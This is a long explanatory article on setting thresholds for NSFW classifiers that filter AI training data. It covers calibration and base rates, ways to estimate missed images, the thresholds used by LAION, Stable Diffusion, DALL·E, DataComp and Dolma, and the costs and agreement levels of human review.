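A more practical problem is that the rule can lead to a threshold that does more harm than another would, as the billion-image example shows. Suppose the developer believes that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, and therefore follows the rule and sets the threshold at 0.1. If each wrong removal counts as one unit of harm and each miss as nine, the total is 52.6 million units (49 million from wrong removals and 3.6 million from misses). That is almost twice the 27.8 million units at a threshold of 0.5, and slightly less than the 55 million at 0.9.

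The rule's arithmetic is correct, but it only works with probabilities, which the invented scores are not. About 40.8 million images score between 0.1 and 0.5. If those scores were probabilities, at least 10% of the images would be explicit, but only 1.6 million, or 3.9%, are.

### When a score is a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it turns out to be right. Among all the images that score 0.3, 30% should be explicit, and the same should hold for every other score s:

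P(explicit | score = s) = s

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. On the 15 occasions when the forecast chance of rain was 40 to 49%, it rained eight times, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have shown this. In the same way, one harmless picture with a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a classifier is badly calibrated, but a thousand pictures with that score, half of them harmless, would.

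Calibration is different from the ability to tell explicit images from harmless ones. In the hypothetical corpus, where 2% of images are explicit, a program that scored every image 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering. A classifier can also rank images very well while its scores are far too high or too low.

Researchers often measure the problem with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more predictions. A value of 0 means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

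Recent measurements of calibration error come mostly from language models that moderate text, and they vary widely. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found errors from 0.127 for one small open model, OLMo-2-7B, to 0.368 for another, Llama-3.1-8B. Llama tended to flag too much, and its confidence was well calibrated on harmful items (0.030) but very poorly calibrated on harmless ones (0.730). OLMo had the lower overall error but missed more harmful items than any other model ranked, so a low calibration error doesn't make a model a good filter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), by contrast, found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in its tests but gave less reliable confidence scores.

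Moving the threshold has little effect on some models because nearly all their scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a moderation model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. If a developer could accept false positives on only 1% of harmless items, the model would have kept about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only a label had smoother scores and a calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple adjustment cut to 1.5%.

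### What a score of 0.9 means at a base rate of 2%

NSFW classifiers are prone to bad calibration because developers usually train them on a collection with plenty of explicit examples. A random sample of the web would contain too few to learn from. *DataComp* (2023), which retrained LAION's detector for its own dataset, describes the training images as roughly balanced between safe and NSFW. A classifier trained on such a set produces scores suited to a corpus where about half the images are explicit. On a corpus where only 2% are, its scores will be much too high.

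The correction is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a classifier that was well calibrated on a half-explicit training set gives an image a score of 0.9.

1. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.
2. The odds in the training set were 1 to 1 before the classifier processed the image, so the whole factor of 9 comes from the image itself.
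3. In a corpus with a base rate of 2%, the odds before processing the image are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
4. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49.
5. Odds of 9 to 49 mean a probability of 9 / (9 + 49), or about 15.5%.

An image that scores 0.9 is probably harmless, but images that score closer to 1 are much more likely to be explicit. At a score of 0.999, the probability is about 95%. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 can therefore have high precision even though most images just above the threshold are harmless.

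*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) expresses the correction as a ratio, the odds in the training set divided by the odds in the real population. Here that ratio is 49, so the developer divides the odds implied by each score by 49.

The same correction changes how a threshold weighs wrong removals against misses. For this classifier, a score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 before the correction and 1 to 1 after it. A developer who removes images above 0.98 is therefore treating a wrong removal and a miss as equally bad, although the uncorrected score would imply that a wrong removal is 49 times as bad. A threshold of 0.1 becomes a probability of about 0.2%, which makes sense only if a miss is 441 times as bad as a wrong removal.

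Base rates also vary within a corpus. An image with the same score of 0.9 would have a 69% chance of being explicit on sites where one image in five is explicit, but less than a 1% chance on sites where one in a thousand is. In 2002, Forsyth noticed that most pornographic sites link to one another, and suggested that a program's classification of a picture should depend on where on the web the picture came from.

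Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that the corpus and the training set differ only in their proportions of explicit and harmless images. The explicit images in the corpus must resemble those in the training set, and the same goes for the harmless images. That is doubtful for LAION's detector, because many of its training images came from keyword searches. A random selection of harmless web images would contain more product photos, screenshots and logos.

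Developers can avoid this assumption by labelling a sample from the corpus itself and fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested such corrections on five small tabular datasets, not images. Discarding examples of the common class until the classes were equal in size raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186. Liu applied the corrections to models balanced a different way, by adding synthetic examples of the rare class, and Platt scaling cut their error from 0.061 to 0.021.

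The worst result came from a dataset with 70 common examples for every rare one, where discarding examples raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left, because a second model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having less data from the effect of changing the base rate.

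Platt scaling isn't a safe default either. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, showed that it may be appropriate after examples have been discarded if it would also have worked on a model trained on the full data. Otherwise, they advise against using it uncritically. Silva Filho and colleagues add that its curve can make overconfident scores worse and miscalibrate scores that were already calibrated.

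Recalibration doesn't make the filter better at finding pornography. A calibration curve that rises throughout leaves the ranking of images unchanged, so the developer of the billion-image corpus would still face the same three combinations of recall and false positives, at different thresholds. The benefit is that each threshold would then correspond to a probability that an image is pornographic. A developer with a labelled sample can also skip calibration, add up the errors at every possible threshold, weighted by how serious each kind is, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. But as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, that search must be repeated whenever the weights or the base rate change, whereas calibrated scores need only a new threshold or a simple correction.

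### Counting what the filter missed

Recall is given in the hypothetical example, but on a real corpus nobody knows how many explicit images the filter missed. Reviewers can easily estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the flagged images and counting how many are explicit. To estimate recall, they also have to search the unflagged images, where explicit ones are rare.

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of how a convenient sample can mislead. The team collected 14 million images that people had made with Stable Diffusion on a public chat server, along with the prompts, and gave each image and prompt an NSFW score. The image scores came from LAION's first detector, which was convolutional. To check it, the team labelled 5,000 images by hand, choosing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images because few in the whole collection scored above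 0.5.

The detector found 97% of the NSFW images in this sample. But unflagged images, which include every image the detector missed, were heavily underrepresented. When the team gave each missed image more weight to correct for this, recall fell from 97% to 30%. The prompt classifier's recall fell from 96% to 67%. Precision stayed at 32% for images and 36% for prompts because it depends only on the flagged items.

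The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. If 2,500 of the labelled images were flagged, a precision of 31.5% means that about 790 of them were NSFW. A recall of 97% means that reviewers found only about 23 NSFW images among the 2,500 unflagged ones. For recall to fall to 30%, each of those 23 must represent about 80 missed images, or more than 1,800 missed for every 790 found. Because this estimate depends on only 23 images, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 20% to about 40%. Even the top of that range is far below the 96% that LAION measured on its own test set.

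The low figure may not apply to photographs from the web. All the images in DiffusionDB are AI-generated, and the server had already blurred many explicit ones, so those that remained may have been unusually hard to detect. Wang and colleagues also mention that their definition of NSFW may have differed from the prompt classifier's.

A random sample avoids the distortion, but it has to be large. In the billion-image example with a threshold of 0.5, 0.21% of the remaining images are explicit, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of them would expect to find two. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate such a share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. By the standard formula, that would take about 47,000 labelled images here. At a threshold of 0.1, it would take about 224,000, because only 0.04% of the remaining images are explicit and a smaller share takes a larger sample to estimate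 with the same relative precision.

A small check can leave a filter's recall very uncertain. The filter that Futeral and colleagues used for mOSCAR removed 0.5% of the images, including NSFW images that made up about 0.3% of the collection. They found no NSFW images in a sample of 1,000 kept images, but that sample is too small to rule out that the filter missed nearly as many NSFW images as it removed, so its recall could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 100%.

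Stratified sampling needs fewer labels than simple random sampling. Reviewers divide the unflagged items into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight the results by the number of items in each band. They can label more items from the bands where the answer is most uncertain and fewer from those where almost everything is harmless. In Wei and colleagues' simulations with toxic comments, the best version needed as few as half the labels that simple random sampling did. An inaccurate or biased classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't distort the result, because people supply the labels.

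*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that Pinterest uses to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its risk score and its number of views. The estimate corrects for this by giving likelier items less weight, so an item 50 times as likely as another to be sampled gets a fiftieth of the weight. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise miss any violations among items that could never be sampled.

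Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of views go to forbidden content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, about half of the violations it reports are false. The same problem affects estimates of recall. Suppose reviewers of the billion-image corpus, filtered at a threshold of 0.1, recognise 90% of the explicit images left in it but mislabel one harmless image in a thousand. They would estimate that 1.3 million explicit images remained, when the true number is 400,000, and would put the filter's recall at 94% instead of 98%.

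If the reviewers' own error rates are known, a standard formula can correct for them:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f and r are the reviewers' false positive rate and recall. Dobi and colleagues estimate both by comparing the model's labels with human judgements on part of the same sample. When explicit images are this rare, the estimate of f has to be very accurate, because most of the measured share consists of false positives.

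## Thresholds used in real datasets

Few developers publish their thresholds. The table compares thresholds from some that do, and includes two OpenAI models for which the company described its choice without giving a number. The only text corpus in the table is Dolma (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which contains three trillion tokens of English from the web, books, code and other sources.

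| Data | Classifier | Threshold | Share removed | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | LAION's detector | 0.5 (suggested) | None, but 3% tagged | Let users decide |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | LAION's detector | 0.1 | No figure given | Remove pornography |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (added training) | LAION's detector | 0.98 | No figure given | Restore pictures of people |
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI's own | No figure given | About 5% | Miss as little as possible |
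| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI's own, broad and narrow | No figure given | No figure given | More data, less bias |
| DataComp, images | Retrained version of LAION's detector | 0.1 | About 14% in a sample | Strict cleaning of raw web data |
| DataComp, captions | Detoxify | 0.1 in any of seven categories | 3.6–7.3% in a sample | Strict cleaning of raw web data |
| LAION-Pop, in *Haste Makes Waste?* | LAION's detector | 0.2 | Under 10% | Keep most of the data |
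| MONET | Three detectors | Any one flag | About 1% | Miss as little as possible |
| Dolma | Two fastText classifiers | 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Keep enough text |

The thresholds can't be ranked by strictness, because each classifier has its own scale. *Haste Makes Waste?*, for example, uses a threshold of 0.2 with two different classifiers. The researchers trained a model on images that scored below 0.2 on LAION's detector, which scores the whole image. They then ran NudeNet on the images their models generated, and counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet found an exposed body part with a confidence of at least 0.2. NudeNet gives a separate confidence score to each box it draws on an image.

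The same change in threshold can affect a single classifier's categories very differently. *DataComp* tested Detoxify on a million captions at two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 doubled the share flagged as sexually explicit, from 1% to 2%, but raised the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4%.

### LAION leaves the choice to users

LAION tried to remove illegal images from LAION-5B but left legal pornography in. It wanted to encourage research on cleaning datasets, so it published an NSFW score for each image and let users decide what to exclude. According to *LAION-5B*, the detector tagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million of 5.85 billion. LAION warned users not to expect a truly safe dataset even after removing every tagged image, and asked developers to state which tagged images they had used. Wang and colleagues also published scores with DiffusionDB and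 let researchers choose the threshold.

LAION suggests a threshold of 0.5, which excludes the most explicit images. Birhane and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because they think the acceptable amount of NSFW material depends on the purpose. A developer building a model to illustrate children's stories may want to remove more material than a developer building one to make stock photos. An earlier dataset, LAION-400M, came with only three labels ("UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW"), so its users couldn't set their own threshold. Birhane and colleagues want dataset makers to publish raw scores from several image and text classifiers and describe what different thresholds remove. But if dataset makers leave the choice to users, anyone who ignores the scores trains on everything.

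### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI used LAION's scores with a much stricter threshold. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a part of LAION-5B that it had filtered for explicit pornography using a threshold of 0.1.

The filter removed much more than pornography. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

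Some users objected to filtering in principle, as well as to its results. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of the online community Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, replied that users could fine-tune the model on NSFW content themselves. He added that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model that included both NSFW content and images of children.

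Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, with the threshold raised to 0.98. It made this version by training an existing model further. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the base model had 1.4 million training steps on data filtered at 0.1, then 220,000 on data filtered at 0.98, so the looser filter applied to only about 14% of the training. For the version that makes larger pictures, it applied to 155,000 of 1.9 million steps, or about 8%.

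A threshold of 0.98 may be less permissive than it sounds. For the hypothetical classifier in the previous section, an image that scored 0.98 had only a 50% chance of being explicit. LAION's detector was trained on a similarly balanced collection, but the comparison holds only if its scores are well calibrated.

Stability AI reported that the new setting still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives, but it gave no counts for either threshold. It also said version 2.1 produced better anatomy and hands. Version 2.1 also had more training, so the looser filter may not be the only cause of the improvement.

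### OpenAI's broad and narrow filters

OpenAI also loosened its filters after a strict start. For DALL·E 2, it had accepted losing about 5% of its data, most of it harmless, and hoped better filters would let it recover some of those images.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI describes loosening the broad filters as having "lowered the threshold", meaning that they removed less. In the terms used here, the threshold went up. The change gave OpenAI more training data and reduced a bias against images of women, which the earlier filters had removed disproportionately.

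Graphic sex is probably easier to filter out than sexual content in general. A filter for all sexual content needs a cutoff somewhere among swimwear, lingerie adverts, nude paintings and pornography, and many pictures will fall close to the cutoff wherever it is set. Fewer harmless pictures resemble graphic sex, so a filter for graphic sex alone can catch most of it with fewer false positives, but it leaves milder material in the training data.

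An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. It also occasionally returned suggestive pictures, particularly of women, for innocent prompts. OpenAI added checks on prompts and outputs, and steered generation away from suggestive results when its output classifier detected them. On a set of prompts designed to provoke unintended suggestive pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7% in the released version. That figure describes the whole system, so it doesn't show how much explicit material the data filters had missed.

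OpenAI published no thresholds for these filters, but it described how it chose one for a related task. To clean the labels used to train its output classifier, it ran the images through a Microsoft service that returns both a score and a yes-or-no result. The yes-or-no results were too unreliable, so the team ranked the images by score, checked an evenly spread sample of 1,024 by hand and set its own threshold. Developers who use someone else's classifier at its default threshold may have the same problem without knowing it.

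### DataComp's two filters

DataComp used a threshold of 0.1 for both captions and images. Together, the two filters removed about 19% of the initial 16.8 billion image–caption pairs from the web, leaving 13.6 billion. Removing duplicates of test images and taking a random sample reduced these to the 12.8 billion pairs published as CommonPool.

The developers discarded a pair if its caption scored above 0.1 in any of Detoxify's seven categories. General toxicity was the most common category, with 3.6% of all captions flagged. The seven shares add up to 7.3%, but categories can overlap, so the total share flagged is between those two figures. The developers chose the threshold after spot checks but still noticed explicit captions that passed. Detoxify had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and text in several languages. Lowering the threshold further produced too many false positives, and at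 0.01 a third of captions counted as obscene.

For images, the developers compared their retrained version of LAION's detector with Google's SafeSearch service on 40,000 random images. At a threshold of 0.1, their classifier flagged 14.4% of the images, while SafeSearch classed 3.5% as adult. At least 10.9% of the sample was therefore flagged by the classifier but not by SafeSearch. That is three quarters of what the classifier flagged, and at the same rate the full download would contain about 1.8 billion such images.

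SafeSearch makes mistakes too, so some of those images may have been explicit. But the developers also looked at images that SafeSearch classed as "racy", a milder category than adult. They found that these were either harmless, suggestive without being explicit, or already classed as adult.

The false positive rates that the developers report relative to Google's SafeSearch are inconsistent with their other published results. At a threshold of 0.1, they report a rate of 3.6%, but the usual definition gives at least 11%. SafeSearch passed 96.5% of the sample, and the classifier flagged part of what SafeSearch passed, amounting to at least 10.9% of the whole sample.

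Another column lists the "true positives" found by manual review, with two at a threshold of 0.1, two at 0.2 and three at 0.3. The developers don't define the term, but they treat a low number as good and the count rises with the threshold, so it probably refers to explicit images that the classifier missed. If so, two misses in 40,000 would mean about 840,000 in the full download, with a plausible range from 100,000 to 3 million. That estimate may not include explicit images that SafeSearch also missed.

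On the same reading, a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged 7.2% of the images, half as many, and missed one more explicit image. DataComp's stricter threshold flagged about 2,900 extra images in the sample to catch that one. A difference of one image could easily be chance, but even if the true difference were five or ten, the stricter threshold would have removed hundreds of extra images for each additional explicit one it caught.

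CommonPool was raw material for experiments in selecting data, and the best training set its developers built from it contained only 1.4 billion image-text pairs. Wrongly removing a beach photo does little harm when most of the remaining pictures will go unused anyway, unless the filter removes much more of some kinds of picture than of others.

### MONET and other recent datasets

When building MONET, Aubin and colleagues removed any image flagged by at least one of three detectors. They tuned the threshold of their own detector by hand and used the recommended threshold for Bumble's. Before running the detectors, they had removed 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from a later, safety-checked release of LAION's data. Together, the two steps removed 2.1% of 121.1 million images.

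This is far below DataComp's 19%, but the two teams applied their safety filters at different stages. DataComp's developers filtered raw downloads. MONET's team took more than 2.8 billion images from its largest sources, LAION and COYO, and discarded small or unattractive ones before safety filtering, leaving about 91 million. Nobody counted how much pornography this removed. MONET's pool also included several million AI-generated images, and the team had used a language model to keep unsafe content out of the prompts for them.

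To check the result, Aubin and colleagues took a small set of NSFW images and inspected the 100 images in the filtered pool that most resembled them. They found nothing harmful. A search like this is more likely than a random sample of the same size to find pornography similar to the starting images, but it can miss other kinds. It also gives no estimate of how many explicit images remain.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) used training images from LAION-Pop, a set of about 600,000 high-resolution pictures, to make a faster version of an existing generator. The filter's threshold was chosen partly because it kept most of the data. The share of images a filter keeps is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how many of the kept images are explicit.

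They also remark that makers of image generators usually don't disclose details of their training data. Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3 doesn't disclose such details, but Mage-Flow's report does.

### Dolma's comparison of two thresholds

Soldaini and colleagues trained language models on text filtered at two very different thresholds, then chose the threshold that had given worse results.

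Dolma's developers trained two fastText classifiers on online comments, one to detect hate and one to detect NSFW text. They ran both on each sentence of their web pages and deleted any sentence that scored above the threshold, keeping the rest of the page. Most scores were close to 0 or 1. They tested a threshold of 0.4, to limit how much text they lost, and one of 0.0004, to remove anything even slightly toxic.

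The higher threshold, 0.4, removed 5.5–7.3% of the text and the lower one, 0.0004, removed 29.1–34.9%, so more than a fifth of the text scored between them. The team picked both thresholds after looking at how the scores were distributed, without deciding how much worse it was to miss a toxic sentence than to delete a harmless one. If the scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.0004 would imply that it was about 2,500 times as bad.

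Soldaini and colleagues compared the thresholds by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, changing only the data. They tested the models on eight sets of questions that measured abilities such as common-sense reasoning. Filtering improved performance, and the stricter threshold generally gave better scores than the looser one.

The Dolma team nevertheless used a threshold of 0.4, because they needed two to three trillion tokens and the stricter filter would have removed too much. Based on the published percentages, it would have removed roughly a quarter or more of the web text that the looser filter kept.

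The shortage surprised the team, which had expected the filters for toxic text, poor quality and duplication to remove many of the same passages, but the overlap was small. Two filters that remove 20% and 30% of a corpus leave 70% of it if the second removes everything the first does, but only 50% if they have no overlap. The team planned to start its next version with more raw web pages so that enough text would remain after applying a stricter threshold.

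The experiment is good evidence that strict filtering need not harm a small model's general abilities, but it didn't test the effect of having less data. Each model trained on at most 150 billion tokens, a small part of what either filter would have left, so neither ran short of data. The team also changed the thresholds for hate and NSFW text together, so it's impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from removing sexual text. Some of it may have come from removing spam or badly written sentences that happened to score above 0.0004. General reasoning tests also wouldn't show whether a model had lost knowledge of contraception or sexual health. Soldaini and colleagues caution that their choices may not suit larger models.

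### Images from NSFW sites

Even after DataComp's strict filtering, CommonPool contains many images from pornographic websites. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of its samples, or 1%, came from sites classed as NSFW.

The true number of explicit images in CommonPool could be higher or lower than 130 million, because the estimate relies on categories that apply to whole sites. Pornographic sites also contain logos, buttons, adverts and portraits of clothed performers. These are the images most likely to pass an image filter, so they are probably overrepresented among the 130 million. Some sites may also be in the wrong category, for example because they sell lingerie or give advice about sex. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out explicit pictures on general forums and image hosts.

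The category is still evidence about the base rate, so a developer could set a lower threshold for those sites or take a larger sample from them for human review.

When Soldaini and colleagues added Reddit posts to Dolma, they excluded 26,123 entire forums that Reddit had banned or that counted as NSFW, including any forum where more than 10% of posts had an NSFW tag. In a forum just above that limit, the rule removes almost nine untagged posts for every tagged one. But the rule needs no classifier, and it also removes explicit posts that users forgot to tag.

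### Hateful captions beside harmless pictures

Birhane and colleagues measured how much hateful text remains in the English part of LAION-5B after filtering by image score at 0.5. They ran a classifier for racism and misogyny on a sample of 12.8 million captions and counted a caption as hateful if it scored above 0.5.

Hateful captions accompanied 6.25% of images above LAION's threshold and 0.24% of images below it, which a user would keep. The image filter therefore removes some hateful text, but most hateful captions remain because far more images fall below the threshold. If LAION's detector flags 3% of images, as it did across LAION-5B, about 55% of the hateful captions would remain, including more than 5 million in the English part alone.

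The text classifier also makes mistakes. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to one caption, a political headline about immigrants, taxes and jobs that many readers would call slanted rather than hateful. It flags only one caption in 400, so false positives like this could make up a large share of the flagged captions. But Birhane and colleagues read some of the captions and found extremely abusive ones, including text about sexual violence against women, paired with inoffensive pictures. They recommend filtering the text and the images together, as DataComp's developers did.

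## What human reviewers decide

People decide what a filter should catch, and software applies the threshold to billions of items. People define "explicit", label the examples a classifier learns from, and check samples to set a threshold or test the result. Developers of training corpora mostly use people for these three tasks. People can also make the final decision on individual items, but this happens mainly on online platforms.

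According to Meta's *how enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule. A separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to human reviewers, who can make the final decision when the model's confidence is low.

Single decisions matter more on a platform than in a training corpus because somebody notices them. A user whose holiday photo disappears can appeal to the platform. People in the EU can also take such disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which is independent of the platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that the number of successful appeals more than doubled when Meta stepped up its enforcement against nudity in late 2024. This suggests that some of the extra removals were mistakes. Developers don't tell photographers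 when they drop a picture from a corpus, and one picture among a billion makes almost no difference to the model. Developers therefore care more about error rates than about any single decision.

### Writing the definition

Labelling definitions cover fewer cases than the people who write them expect. In March 2022 a worker in Kenya labelling text for OpenAI reached a story that began with a rape and later described the victim as joining in. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no answer in the project's documents (*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, 2023).

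A change in how reviewers apply a definition can also look like a change in the material. Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much nudity appears on Facebook and Instagram. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the estimate rose on both platforms, and Meta attributed this largely to new training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Similarly, a developer who rewrites the labelling instructions between two versions of a corpus can't compare the measured shares of explicit images in each.

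### How labellers trained OpenAI's filter

OpenAI trained a first classifier for DALL·E 2 on a few hundred labelled images per category, then had to choose which of its hundreds of millions of unlabelled images people should label next. A random selection would have wasted most of the reviewers' time on images the classifier already got right.

To reduce false positives in the next version of the classifier, the team set the threshold low enough to flag nearly every explicit image the current version could detect, along with many harmless ones. Labellers then reviewed the flagged images. Most were harmless, and these became training examples of what the next version should not flag. The low threshold also meant that labellers saw fewer disturbing images per hour. But they reviewed only flagged images, so they couldn't find explicit images that the classifier had missed.

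To find explicit images that the classifier missed, OpenAI's team split its labelled images into a training part and a test part in hundreds of different ways and trained a new classifier on each split. The classifiers kept marking some explicit images as harmless whenever those images were in the test part. The team searched the unlabelled collection for the images most similar to these (their "nearest neighbours") and had people label the results. If the classifiers kept missing one charcoal nude, for example, the search might find a hundred more. OpenAI had enough computing power to do the training and searching in minutes.

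The search starts from explicit images that somebody has already labelled, so it is unlikely to find a kind of pornography that resembles nothing in the labelled set. OpenAI also still set the filter's final threshold low, so the finished filter was imprecise despite the labels.

### The review band

A review band has two thresholds. The filter keeps everything below the lower one and removes everything above the upper one, and people decide on the rest.

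In the hypothetical billion-image corpus, 53.6 million images score between 0.1 and 0.9, of which 5.6 million are explicit. If reviewers judged all of these correctly, the corpus would keep only 400,000 explicit images, as with a single threshold of 0.1, and lose only 980,000 harmless ones, as with a threshold of 0.9. If they instead recognised 90% of the explicit images they reviewed and wrongly rejected 2% of the harmless ones, the corpus would still keep only 960,000 explicit images and lose 1.94 million harmless ones, compared with 2 million and 9.8 million under a single threshold of 0.5.

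The difficulty with human review is the time it takes. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, note that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing the band would take about 149,000 hours, or 74 working years.

A large AI company could afford to have people review the whole band, at least for a corpus of this size and with one reviewer per image, but a university team could not. Meta's *detecting violations* reports that the company has over 15,000 reviewers, who could finish the band in about ten hours. At $12.50 an hour, the rate OpenAI paid a contractor for labelling in Kenya, the work would cost about $1.9 million.

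A better explanation for why developers seldom do this is that a harmless image is worth so little to them. Let k be the cost of one review, and suppose that reviewers are always right. Review is worthwhile only if k is lower than both the expected cost of keeping the image, p × c_m, and the expected cost of removing it, (1 − p) × c_r. As before, p is the probability that the image is explicit, and c_m and c_r are the costs of a miss and a wrong removal. The condition means that

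k / c_m < p < 1 − k / c_r

Suppose that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal and that paying for a review is half as bad as a wrong removal. The review band then runs from a probability of about 5.6% to 50%. If paying for a review is 90% as bad as a wrong removal, the band disappears, and the developer does best with a single threshold of 10%. Ten seconds of a person's time may well be worth more than one beach photo out of a billion images. It is probably worth less than a clinical photograph of a rare disease, so a developer could sensibly have people review medical pictures and let the classifier decide the rest.

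### What a clean sample proves

Checking a sample is much cheaper. At ten seconds each, 10,000 images take 28 hours.

The limit of about 0.3% on the explicit share of mOSCAR, where Futeral and colleagues found nothing explicit in a sample of 1,000, comes from asking how high the share could be before such a result became unlikely. If 0.3% of the kept images were explicit, each randomly chosen image would have a 99.7% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 1,000 were harmless would be

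0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a team inspects a random sample of 1,000 images and finds none that are explicit, it can be 95% confident that the share of explicit images is no more than about 0.3%. With any higher share, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images inspected, so a clean sample of 10,000 would lower it to 0.03%.

A sample of 1,000 images with no explicit ones rules out a filter that lets many through. In the billion-image corpus, the chance of such a clean sample is only 0.2% with a filter threshold of 0.9, 13% with 0.5 and 65% with 0.1. Even the strictest of the three filters would therefore fail the test about a third of the time.

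The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every explicit image in it. If they recognise only three in four, the limit for mOSCAR rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

Samples of removed images are more informative, because explicit images are common among them. Futeral and colleagues measured a precision of 63.4% on 1,000 removed images, and the margin of error is only about three percentage points. Developers also use samples to choose a threshold before filtering. DataComp's team did this by spot-checking captions.

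### How often reviewers agree

All these calculations treat the reviewer's answer as correct. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested how well two people agreed with each other and with automatic filters. They took text from Common Crawl, only part of it sexual, and ran it through three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) and four filters, including a list of sexual words and a classifier from Dolma. Two linguistics students on an internship then marked whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and could explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it.

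The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but that partly reflects how seldom either of them wanted to remove anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance would have given about 72% agreement. If both students removed the same number of sentences, each removed about 83, and they had only about 46 of those in common.

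Reviewers marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but marked an escort agency's advert for keeping because sex workers might otherwise "feel unrepresented". Both concerns are reasonable, and either could apply to both adverts. On most platforms, a single moderator would settle such a case for lack of time. *Venire* (Koshy and Choi, 2024) introduced a system that uses machine learning to guide cases to a panel instead, and found that it helped moderators resolve difficult cases more confidently.

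The students disagreed with the filters far more than with each other. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which a student wanted to keep as health information.

The share of harmless text in what these filters remove from the web is probably lower than 88.5%, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, where a filter is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 sentences. The guardrails agree about 800 of them, and people would keep 20% of those. The guardrails disagree about the other 200, and people would keep 90% of those. People would then keep 340 of the 1,000, or 34%, but they would keep 55% of a sample drawn half from each group.

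The source material was also unusual because the study used sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass. They consider two annotators enough to show that people systematically disagree with the filters, but not enough to show how judgments vary between cultures.

### Deferring to the machine

The students' willingness to overrule the filters may not be typical of reviewers who work with a classifier every day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. This bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

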